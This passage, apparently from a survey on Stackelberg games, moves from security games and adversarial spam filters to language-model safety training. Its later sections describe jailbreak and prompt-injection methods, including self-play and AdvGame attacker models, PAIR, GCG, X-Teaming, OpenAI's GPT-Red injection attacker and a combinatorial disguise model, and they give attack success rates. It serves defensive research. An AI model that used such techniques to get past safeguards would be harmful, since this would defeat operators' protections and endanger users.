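| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, no leader chooses the Stackelberg action when there is noise. In Huck and Müller's experiment, noise discouraged leaders from choosing it at first, but with experience most leaders did, and most followers responded accordingly. Huck and Müller attributed the decline in Stackelberg play without noise to boredom. The test was small, with students playing five rounds, but the results are clear evidence against a total loss of the leader's advantage.

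Similar disputes arise when observation is accurate but costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of looking gives the players the same payoffs as if the follower could not look. A follower who is sure of the leader's action has no reason to pay to see it. Mixing can again help the leader. If looking costs 0.01 in the game with four outcomes, the leader can play Down 99 percent of the time while the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays Right without looking, and the leader still gets 3. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) likewise finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment when the follower pays for a more precise signal.

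### Learning a mixture from a few observations

Bagwell's leader commits to one action, but a defender who commits to a mixture faces a different difficulty, because the attacker sees only whether the guard was there on each day, not the underlying probability. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who sees a fixed number of the leader's moves and responds to their frequencies. They prove that when a game is not zero-sum and the best commitment is a mixture, that commitment is not robust to the follower's uncertainty about the probabilities.

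In the game with four outcomes, the leader's best commitment is to play Up half the time. A follower who has seen an odd number of moves has a one-half chance of having seen Up more than half the time, in which case it plays Left. So the leader averages 2.5 instead of 3.5. More observations do not help, because the follower's choice changes exactly at one half. Playing Up less than half the time gives the leader some protection.

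| Probability of Up | Leader's payoff, 25 moves seen | Leader's payoff, 101 moves seen | Leader's payoff, probability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.4 | 3.09 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| 0.3 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.30 |

The leader should stay further from the tipping point when the follower has seen less. Muthukumar and Sahai give a fast way to construct such commitments, and the leader's payoff from them approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the number of observations grows. They also show that a leader can gain only a little by exploiting the follower's confusion.

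That bound applies to a follower who trusts the frequencies. Muthukumar and Sahai contrast this follower with a 2010 model by James Pita and colleagues, in which the attacker partly keeps its initial belief that all targets are equally protected. That belief can help the defender a great deal. In the earlier game, one guard protects two targets, A and B, which are worth 1 each to the defender and 3 and 1 to the attacker. An attacker whose estimate moved only halfway from equal coverage to the true coverage would still strike A if the guard were there almost every day, so the defender would lose very little. A defender who counted on this and was wrong would lose almost 1 at B.

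An attacker may know the defender's probabilities and also get an unreliable tip about where the guard is today. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, show that the leader's payoff then lies between what it gets when its action is hidden and what it gets when its action is fully visible. In matching pennies, a second player with a tip that is right 60 percent of the time wins an average of 0.2 of a penny per round, even if the first player flips a fair coin.

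### Mistakes and quantal response

An attacker who knows the coverage may still choose badly. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a model of such mistakes in 1995, called quantal response. The follower plays every action with some probability, and the probability rises with the action's payoff. If action *i* pays the follower *u*ᵢ, the usual formula is

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\varphi u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\varphi u_j}}.$$

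The parameter φ measures how reliably the follower picks the better action. When φ is zero, the follower chooses at random, and as φ grows, its choices approach a best response. For any positive φ, the follower is less likely to make a large mistake than a small one.

In the game with two targets, let *c* be the share of the guard's time spent at A, with the rest spent at B. The attacker's expected payoff is 3(1 − *c*) at A and *c* at B. The table compares a perfect attacker with a quantal one whose φ is 5.

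| Coverage of A | Attacker's payoff at A / at B | Chance that the quantal attacker strikes A | Defender's loss, perfect attacker | Defender's loss, quantal attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 / 0.50 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 1.05 / 0.65 | 88% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 73% | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The Stackelberg coverage of 0.75 does no better against the quantal attacker than splitting the guard's time equally. It makes A only slightly more attractive than B, so the quantal attacker chooses the two almost equally often. The best coverage against this attacker is about 0.65.

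Models of this kind have outperformed perfect best response in experiments with people. In 2013 Thanh Nguyen, Rong Yang and colleagues reported on more than 500 people who played the attacker in some 11,000 security games. Their version of quantal response replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of a target's coverage, reward and penalty, with weights fitted to earlier choices. The defender did better with coverage based on this model than with coverage that assumed a perfect attacker, including when the players were security intelligence experts, who made fewer mistakes than online workers. The participants knew the payoffs and had little at stake, so the experiments show how people choose among known targets but not what a real attacker wants.

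### Attackers with different aims

A defender who does not know what an attacker wants can model the situation as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, which has several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and a known probability. The defender commits to the one strategy that maximizes its expected payoff across the types, given that each type will play its own best response. The DOBSS algorithm solves these games.

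Suppose that in the game with two targets a second type of attacker values B at 3 and A at 1. A defender who could tell the types apart would lose 1/4 against either. If the defender cannot tell them apart and they are equally likely, it loses 1/2 on average at any coverage of A between 1/4 and 3/4, because changing the coverage within that range reduces its loss against one type and increases its loss against the other by the same amount. In this case, knowing the possible types helps the defender no more than knowing nothing about the attacker. If 80 percent of attackers are of the original type, the defender should cover A three-quarters of the time, and it loses 0.35 on average.

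A leader can do better than this if it has clues about who is coming. Balcan and colleagues study a leader who sees some context before each round, such as camera footage that helps a wildlife park predict the kind of intruder. The leader knows the payoffs of every type but learns which one it faced only after the round. If an adversary may choose both the contexts and the types freely, the leader's total shortfall, compared with a leader who always knew the type, can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the link between context and type belongs to a known family of rules, the leader can sometimes do much better. Balcan and colleagues define a measure of how hard this is, which depends on the payoffs as well as on the rules. In some games the leader can learn to play optimally even though it could never learn to predict the type reliably, because it doesn't need to tell two attackers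 apart if the same defense is best against both.

### Robust commitments

Quantal response requires an estimate of φ, and Bayesian games require probabilities for the types. A robust Stackelberg equilibrium needs only a bound on how far the follower may fall short of its best payoff. The leader assumes that the follower may choose any action within δ of its best and that it picks the one worst for the leader. Bulinski and colleagues recommend considering such methods when the best commitment is a mixture. In symbols, the leader solves

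$$\sup_{x} \; \min_{j \in B_\delta(x)} u_L(x,j), \qquad B_\delta(x) = \{\, j : u_F(x,j) \ge \max_{k} u_F(x,k) - \delta \,\}.$$

In the game with two targets and a δ of 0.1, the attacker's payoff at A must exceed its payoff at B by more than 0.1, so the coverage of A must stay just below 0.725. The defender's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.275, but it no longer risks losing 0.75 at B. In the game with four outcomes, the leader can guarantee just under 3.5 − δ/2 as long as δ is below 1. At a δ of 1, even a commitment to Down no longer rules out Left, and the guarantee drops from about 3 to 2, which the leader gets by playing Up without any commitment. In both games, a small allowance for error reduces the committed player's payoff only slightly, but a large enough one can remove the whole benefit of commitment.

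In 2012, Pita and colleagues limited the defender's extra loss to a fixed fraction of what the attacker gives up by choosing a worse target. The fitted quantal model did better than this method in the 2013 experiments, so a defender who has data on attackers' past choices can benefit from using it.

Some attackers may accept any result that is good enough. Bulinski and colleagues use counterexamples to show that a leader can do worse against such a follower than against one who maximizes, even if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. This disproves a conjecture that was plausible because a follower who is easily satisfied has more acceptable actions for the leader to benefit from. The conjecture does hold whenever the original game has a pure optimal commitment.

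### Attackers who lie about what they want

A defender can also try to learn the attacker's payoffs by committing to one coverage after another and recording which target the attacker strikes. Gan and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this. In the game with two targets, the attacker can behave as if it valued A at only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and splits its coverage equally. The attacker keeps striking A, where it now gains 3/2 on average instead of 3/4, while the defender's loss doubles. The defender cannot detect the lie, because an honest attacker with those payoffs would behave the same way.

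Gan and colleagues prove that, in security games, the attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to choose maximin coverage, which gives the defender the best payoff it can guarantee against any attack. The defender never accepts less than this payoff, so the target the attacker strikes must have enough coverage to provide it. Maximin coverage can give every target just the minimum coverage needed, and the attacker can then strike the one it likes best. The defender learns nothing from watching the attacker, since it could have computed the maximin coverage without doing so.

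*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to all finite Stackelberg games. In one example, the follower can either take a fixed payoff α or play along with the leader. If the follower plays along, the leader's first action gives the leader 1 and the follower 0, and the second action gives the leader 0 and the follower 1. If the follower takes α, the leader gets 0. The leader therefore uses its first action with probability 1 − α, the highest probability at which the follower will still play along. If α is really 0.1, the leader gets 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower instead behaves as if α were 0.9, the leader gets 0.1 and the follower 0.9.

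Such lies have the same limit as in security games. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can make the leader learn a given outcome if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower can find the most profitable lie quickly by solving one linear program for each of its actions. Both papers assume that the follower keeps up the pretense after the learning ends, and Gan and colleagues leave out what the players lose while it lasts. An attacker who strikes rarely or wants quick results may find lying less worthwhile.

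Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy, a rule that fixes in advance which coverage it will use for each set of payoffs it might learn. In the example, the defender could cover A 50 percent of the time and B 49 percent whenever it learns that the targets are equally attractive. An attacker who wants to keep up the lie must then strike B and gains only about 1/2, less than the 3/4 it would get by being honest. For security games with a finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm for the best policy, under which no type gains by lying.

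Gan and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated games. When all the attacker types had random payoffs, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff very little. When the list also included a type whose payoffs were the exact opposite of the defender's, ignoring deception reduced it much more, and the best policy recovered most of the loss. The algorithm needs the full list of types. When the list is unknown, they suggest a rule based on quantal response, which adds randomness to the outcome so that a lying attacker cannot count on the result it wants. A defender can also avoid learning and use only rough bounds on the attacker's payoffs, which leaves nothing to manipulate but gives a weaker defense.

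A defender can also deceive an attacker, for example by giving false answers when the attacker probes the defender's system. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) analyzes a leader who manipulates a follower that learns from its own past rewards.

### When a perfect attacker is a cautious assumption

In a zero-sum game, the defender can safely assume that the attacker is fully informed, rational and honest, because its coverage caps its average loss even against an attacker who cannot see the coverage, miscalculates or lies. Poor observation can even help the leader. In a zero-sum example from Muthukumar and Sahai, the leader's best commitment is worth 1/2 against a fully informed follower and 3/4 against one who has seen a single move.

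A defender who plans for a perfect attacker gives up some gains against an imperfect one, though these may be small. In the game with three targets, if the attacker follows quantal response with a φ of 1, shifting coverage from 2/3, 1/3 and 0 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0 would cut the defender's loss from 2 to 1.98. Against a perfect attacker, the same shift would raise the loss to 2.1.

When the payoffs are not opposed, the defender's Stackelberg strategy depends on steering the attacker toward a particular reply, so assuming a perfect attacker can be risky. In the two-target game, the Stackelberg coverage does better than equal coverage only if the attacker chooses A more than half the time. An attacker that lies consistently about its aims can remove the defender's gain from steering but cannot push the defender below its maximin payoff. A careless or badly informed attacker can push the defender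 below that payoff, because it may strike B by accident.

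## Training a model against an attacker who responds

A defender who relies on machine learning chooses the parameters of a model rather than how often to guard a target. It usually does this by training the model on examples of past attacks. A spam filter, for instance, learns from old mail which words are signs of spam. Once the filter is in use, spammers rewrite their messages to get past it, so the old mail becomes a poor guide. Researchers have therefore tried to build the attacker's response into the training.

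### A filter that anticipates the spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier starts as naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail and blocks a message whose total score is too high. A spammer can lower the total by adding harmless words or replacing suspicious words with synonyms. Each change has a cost, so the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth.

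Dalvi and colleagues then built a second filter that accounts for these changes. When a message looks legitimate, this filter identifies which spam messages a spammer would have turned into it, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. The results below are for filters that treat blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as delivering a spam message.

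| Filter and spammer | Spam delivered, of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes, spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Second filter, spammer adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, spammer uses synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Second filter, spammer uses synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The second filter has the advantage of moving last, because the spammer prepares its messages for naive Bayes and the new filter responds to those messages. Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue, with the spammer and the filter each adapting to the other. The new filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium. When the spammer filled its messages with harmless words, those words became signs of spam. The spammer then stopped using them until they looked harmless again. Players in matching pennies would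 cycle in the same way if each kept responding to the other's last choice.

### The Stackelberg prediction game

A spam filter often stays in place while spammers study it. In 2011 Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer proposed the Stackelberg prediction game, which has the same order of moves. The learner commits to a model, then the attacker sees it and alters the data. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) describes the game as sequential and not zero-sum.

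Suppose a filter gives every message a score and blocks those that score at or above a threshold. Spam scores 7 and all legitimate messages score lower, so a threshold of 7 would have made no mistakes on old mail. The spammer can lower a message's score at a cost of 1 per point, and getting through is worth 2. At a threshold of 7, a tiny change is enough to get through. At a threshold of 6, evasion costs just over 1, so the spammer still gains almost 1. At a threshold of 5, evasion costs just over 2, which is more than it is worth, so the spammer leaves the message unchanged and the filter blocks it. However, the filter also blocks legitimate mail that scores between 5 and 6, which a threshold of 6 would have delivered.

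To see whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, suppose there are 100 spam messages, four legitimate messages that score between 5 and 6, and one legitimate message that scores between 6 and 7. The learner loses 1 for each spam message it delivers and 10 for each legitimate message it blocks.

| Threshold | Spammer's best response | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
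| 7 | Lower the score slightly | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | Lower the score by just over 1 | 100 | 1 | 110 |
| 5 | Change nothing | 0 | 5 | 50 |

The threshold of 6 is the worst of the three because it blocks legitimate mail without stopping any spam. If the loss from blocking a legitimate message were 100 instead of 10, the learner would do best to keep the threshold at 7 and let the spam through.

The general problem has the same two levels. The learner minimizes its loss, subject to the attacker having altered the data optimally at a cost. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) sets out a version in which a model with weights *w* predicts a value for each example. The attacker wants the prediction for example *i* to be *z*ᵢ instead of the true value *y*ᵢ, and changes the example's features from *x*ᵢ to *x̂*ᵢ:

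$$\min_{w} \sum_i \left(w^\top \hat{x}_i - y_i\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{x}_i = \arg\min_{x'} \left[\left(w^\top x' - z_i\right)^2 + \gamma \lVert x' - x_i \rVert^2\right].$$

The number γ sets how much the attacker pays for moving away from the original features. In this version the attacker's problem has an exact solution, and the prediction after the change is

$$w^\top \hat{x}_i = \frac{\gamma\, w^\top x_i + \lVert w \rVert^2 z_i}{\gamma + \lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

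This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target. If γ is 1, the attacker moves the prediction halfway to its target when the squared length of *w* is 1, and nine-tenths of the way when it is 9. Large weights make the model more sensitive to its inputs and therefore easier to manipulate, so the learner has a reason to keep them small even when larger ones would fit the old data better.

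Substituting this formula into the learner's problem leaves a single minimization. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) reports that this minimization can be solved in polynomial time. The two-level problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Brückner and Scheffer's game also assumes that the attacker knows the model fully and that the learner knows the attacker's costs and possible actions, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out. In the spam example, if getting through were worth 2.5 to the spammer instead of 2, the spammer would evade the threshold of 5. The learner would then lose 150, more than at any threshold in the table. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) extends a cautious version of the model in which the attacker breaks ties against the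 learner. This protects a learner who knows the attacker's costs, but not one who has misjudged them.

### Adversarial training as a zero-sum game

A neural network that recognizes images can fail when someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training protects against this by training the network on images altered to fool it. In the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard, the attacker may change an image *x* by any amount η up to a limit ε, at no cost, and cannot go beyond the limit. The network's parameters θ solve

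$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta), y\big)\right],$$

where *f*_θ(*x* + η) is the network's output for the altered image, *y* is the correct label and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The attacker maximizes the same quantity that the defender minimizes, so this is a zero-sum game. The defender moves first, since the attacker's maximum is taken separately for every choice of θ. During training, the algorithm holds the network fixed, searches for the most damaging changes to a batch of images, updates the network on the altered images and repeats.

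As in other zero-sum games, the maximum is an upper bound on the defender's average loss, whatever the attacker's goal, provided the attacker stays within ε. But the defender commits to a single network that the attacker can see, like a player in matching pennies who must show a coin before the other player chooses. Some researchers have therefore proposed mixtures of classifiers, which let the defender randomize.

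The limit on the loss holds only if the search finds the maximum. Training searches with a few steps that follow the slope of the loss, which may miss the most damaging change. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore never lower than the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak search can make it much higher. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) compares networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly at the end of training.

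| Attack used in training | No attack | One-step attack | Ten-step attack | APGD, another multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 75.4 | 94.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Ten-step | 83.2 | 47.4 | 39.9 | 42.6 |
| Ten-step, with Robey and colleagues' method | 85.3 | 51.1 | 45.4 | 44.1 |

The first network looks by far the most robust when tested with the one-step attack it was trained on, but APGD fooled it on every image. The one-step attack even increased the network's accuracy compared with no attack. Training had found parameters for which the one-step search fails, but a better search could still find damaging changes.

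### Different goals for the two players

Robey and colleagues argue that a better search does not solve the whole problem, because the attacker in training is searching for the wrong thing. Both players care whether the network picks the wrong class. This error counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so it changes in sudden jumps and the algorithm cannot follow its slope. The algorithm uses a smooth loss instead, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suitably scaled, this loss is always at least as large as the error. The defender can therefore limit the error by lowering the loss, but an attacker who raises the loss may not cause any errors.

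Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes. One change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and each of the others 0.1. The network is still right, and the loss is 2.21. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the network is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes the loss picks the first change and misses the successful attack.

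Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the correct one. This amount is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake, and it is smooth enough for the attacker to search for each wrong class in turn. The defender still minimizes the usual loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

The change has modest benefits. Standard adversarial training often loses robustness late in training, and their method largely avoids this. In the table it scores 5.5 points higher than the standard ten-step method against the ten-step attack, but only 1.5 points higher against APGD. When they kept the best network from each training run, the two methods were level against APGD. Their attack is also a good test of other people's networks. On nine published models, its results were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack,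 a combination of four attacks that takes much more computation. The objection concerns the goals used in training, since the real conflict over classification errors is still zero-sum. With language models, it is less clear that the conflict is zero-sum.

### One language model playing both sides

An attacker on a language model can use another language model to write its prompts, instead of searching through small pixel changes. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. As attacker, the model receives a simple request, harmful or benign, and rewrites it to trick the defender. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. In each role, it plans its move in private reasoning that the other role does not see. A separate classifier then judges whether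 the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. The defender earns rewards for giving safe answers, refusing harmful requests and helping with benign ones, and loses reward for doing the opposite. The attacker's rewards are the reverse of the defender's. Training must include benign requests, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. Additional rewards for following the required format and preserving the original request's meaning are not part of the zero-sum game.

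Liu and colleagues trained five models this way and compared them with the originals and with versions trained on fixed sets of attacks. They mixed ordinary conversations into the training of both trained versions to preserve general ability. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model. The first four columns give the attack success rate, here the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

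| Version | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 |
| Self-play | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 |

Self-play did better than training on fixed attacks on three of the four sets and about equally well on DAN, though it slightly increased unwanted refusals. These sets contain prewritten prompts, so Liu and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompt after seeing the answers, succeeded on 21.8 percent of harmful goals against the original model and 10.8 percent after self-play. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 76 percent before self-play and still succeeded on 66 percent after it.

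Training the defender alongside the attacker helps because it makes the attacker vary its tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 percent of its attacks relied on one tactic. Once the attacker found a tactic that worked, it had no reason to look for others. In self-play, the defender learns to resist each tactic, so the attacker has to find new ones, and no tactic made up more than 30 percent of its attacks.

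### Two models with different rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using a single model as both attacker and defender, and to the zero-sum rewards. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender, so their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. They also argue that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's task too easy, because it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request. In AdvGame, the attacker gains when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a benign one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

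AdvGame also has the judge, a language model, compare two answers and pick the better one instead of scoring each answer. Paulus and colleagues consider this more reliable and harder for the players to exploit. They compared AdvGame with the original models and with Liu and colleagues' self-play. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. WildJailbreak and DAN use fixed prompts, and the next three columns give the percentage of harmful goals on which an adaptive attack succeeded.

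| Version | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| Self-play | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 94.4 |

AdvGame greatly reduced the success of PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts. It did no better than self-play against GCG, which uses the model's internals to build an unreadable string of characters. Paulus and colleagues had aimed to defend only against natural-language attacks, and their training attacker wrote no other kind. The gains were less even on a second model, Llama3.1-8B. AdvGame cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.6 to 6.4 percent, but the rate on DAN was 42.0 percent, against 32.3 for self-play. The model also answered only 69.9 percent of benign requests that looked suspicious, down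 from 98.8.

The two papers' figures are not directly comparable. For PAIR against the original Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 30.5 percent, while Paulus and colleagues report 45.0 percent.

Paulus and colleagues also tested which parts of AdvGame matter. The WildJailbreak rate rose from 8.5 to 16.6 percent when the attacker learned only the required format and did not improve during training. It rose to 30.8 percent when the judge scored answers one at a time, and to 49.5 percent, worse than self-play, when the models generated their training examples directly instead of through a running average of their recent versions. An attacker that improves helps, but on this measure the judge and the stability of the training matter more. The comparison with self-play therefore does not show that AdvGame did better because it dropped the zero-sum rewards.

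### What the equilibrium guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. In the proof, the defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe answer and exactly 0 for a plain refusal. Suppose the equilibrium defender answered some prompt unsafely. The attacker could then send only that prompt, and the defender would get −1. The attacker does at least that well at an equilibrium, so the defender must be getting −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing every prompt, so it is not playing a best response, and the strategies are not an equilibrium.

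The argument is sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. It requires an attacker that can send any prompt, but in training the attacker rewrites a limited set of requests and is penalized for drifting far from the way the original model writes. Its prompts therefore cover only part of what a real attacker could try, and the GCG results show the same gap in AdvGame.

The proof also relies on a defender that refuses everything. Liu and colleagues extend the guarantee to their full training method by treating the additional rewards as limits on what each player may do, and they state that the theorem still applies unchanged. But one of those limits is that the defender must not refuse benign requests, so the proof needs a different fallback. The natural one is a defender that is safe on every prompt and also helps with the benign ones. The argument works if the model can play such a strategy,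 but whether it can is the question safety training is meant to answer.

"Safe" here also means judged safe by the classifier, so an attacker can still benefit from the classifier's mistakes. Sharing one set of parameters between the attacker and defender adds another difficulty, because an update can change both roles at once, while a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one player's strategy at a time.

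Finally, the guarantee requires the players to reach the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that training gets there, and Dalvi and colleagues' spam game never reached equilibrium. In self-play, the defender was eventually safe almost every time against its own attacker, but Qwen2.5-14B still gave harmful answers to 37.2 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts. Those prompts were not part of the game, but a defender with the guaranteed property would have resisted them too, apart from disagreements about what counts as harmful.

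Paulus and colleagues claim that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium if each model can choose its output separately for every input. A real network cannot do this, because an update that changes one answer changes others. They also argue that the defender's best strategy does not depend on the attacker. But the strategy they write down depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful, while the deployed defender sees only the rewritten prompt and, as they note, has to infer the rest. Jailbreaks work by making it unclear whether a prompt came from a harmful or a benign request. The best answer then depends on how often each kind of request leads to that prompt, and so on what the attacker does.

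### From training to release

During training, neither player is really the leader, because each adapts to the other's current version, and any weakness the attacker finds can disappear in the next update. At release, the developer commits to one version of the defender, which attackers can study for as long as it stays in service. The version that was hardest for the training attacker to beat at the time may not be the one that holds up best against an attacker with more time.

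In a zero-sum game, a defender's equilibrium strategy is also the best strategy it can commit to. This result does not carry over to AdvGame, because its defender has adapted to an attacker with particular aims. A real attacker may have other aims, such as eliciting gibberish, which AdvGame's attacker gets no reward for.

OpenAI has trained a much larger attacker that comes closer to the follower in a Stackelberg game. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained mainly to carry out prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads while working, such as a web page. Before submitting an attack, the model can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on its responses, and only the final version counts. It trains against a varied group of defenders that are learning at the same time, so it cannot rely on one defender's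 quirks. The attacker is rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their assigned tasks.

OpenAI has trained each of its main models since GPT-5.2 against successively stronger versions of this attacker. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red finds working attacks on every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6, which was trained against GPT-Red itself. Some of those earlier models had trained against earlier versions of the attacker, but GPT-Red still beat them once they could no longer change. These are OpenAI's own results, but they are more credible because they show weaknesses in its own earlier defenses. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model so far against prompt injection, but they write that robustness "remains far from solved".

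## Fixed safeguards in language models: what the game predicts and what tests show

A jailbreak can disguise a harmful request as almost anything, such as a poem or a coded message, and the developer cannot prepare for every disguise. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an attacker with many disguises and a defender with a limited budget. Its main result is a short formula for how often the attacker succeeds, which predicts poor results for the defender. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, some of which fit real models better than others.

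### Aims, disguises and a budget

In the game, chance draws the attacker's aim from a list, with probability *p*(*i*) for aim *i*. The attacker hides the aim with a combination of one or more skills, such as metaphor or role-play. The model answers, and a filter that sees both the prompt and the answer decides whether to block the request. The attacker gets 1 if the request goes through and 0 if the filter blocks it. The defender tries to minimize this payoff, so the game is zero-sum.

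The defender has *c* units of effort to divide among pairs of an aim and a combination. Effort is anything that makes the safeguards better at recognizing a pair, such as training examples or computing time. In the simplest version, the filter always catches a pair that gets one unit and catches a pair that gets half a unit half the time, and effort on one combination doesn't help against the others. The attacker knows how well the defender protects every pair and uses the least protected combination for its aim. Wu and colleagues prove that this attacker does at least as well as one who always uses the same skill or one who looks for good skills by trial and error.

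The game resembles the airport problem, except that each randomly chosen target has one possible way in for every combination, and the attacker needs only one of them to work.

### How combinations outrun the budget

Let *N* be the number of combinations. A defender who spends *b* units on an aim should spread them evenly, because the attacker will use the least protected combination and any uneven split leaves one with less than *b*/*N*. Each unit spent on aim *i* therefore stops an extra *p*(*i*)/*N* of all attacks. That gain is largest for the most likely aim, so the defender spends the whole budget there. As long as the budget is no larger than *N*, the attacker's equilibrium success rate is

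$$J^* = 1 - \frac{c}{N}\,\max_i p(i).$$

Suppose there are 20 skills, a budget of 20 and ten equally likely aims.

| Skills combined | Combinations | Attacker's success rate | Budget that would stop every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.900 | 200 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.989 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.998 | 11,400 |

If attackers use one skill at a time, the defender can block one aim completely, but attackers with the other nine aims all succeed. Spreading the budget over all ten aims stops the same share of attacks on average, because the filter then catches each pair of aim and skill one time in ten. If attackers combine three skills, the defender has less than a 2 percent chance of stopping an attack, even one with the aim that gets the whole budget.

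Wu and colleagues show that the defender does worst when all of the attacker's aims are equally likely. If one aim made up half of all requests, the attacker's success rate with single skills would fall to 0.5. With three skills combined it would still be 0.991, so knowing what attackers want helps little once they can combine enough skills.

Keeping the safeguards secret would not help this defender, because the attacker's advantage does not come from moving second. An attacker who knew nothing about the safeguards and picked a combination uniformly at random would succeed at least as often as in the formula, since each unit of the defender's effort would still catch at most max *p*(*i*)/*N* of the attacks.

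### Whether protection carries over

The formula changes a great deal if effort against one combination also protects against others. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their general version, which uses a table of transfer rates to show how much effort spent on each combination protects every other. If each unit of effort gives a tenth as much protection against every other combination for the same aim, about ten units stop one aim completely when three skills are combined. The budget of 20 covers two aims, and the attacker's success rate falls from 0.998 to 0.80. Adding more skills cannot raise it above 0.80, because protection that reaches every combination does not weaken as the number of combinations grows.

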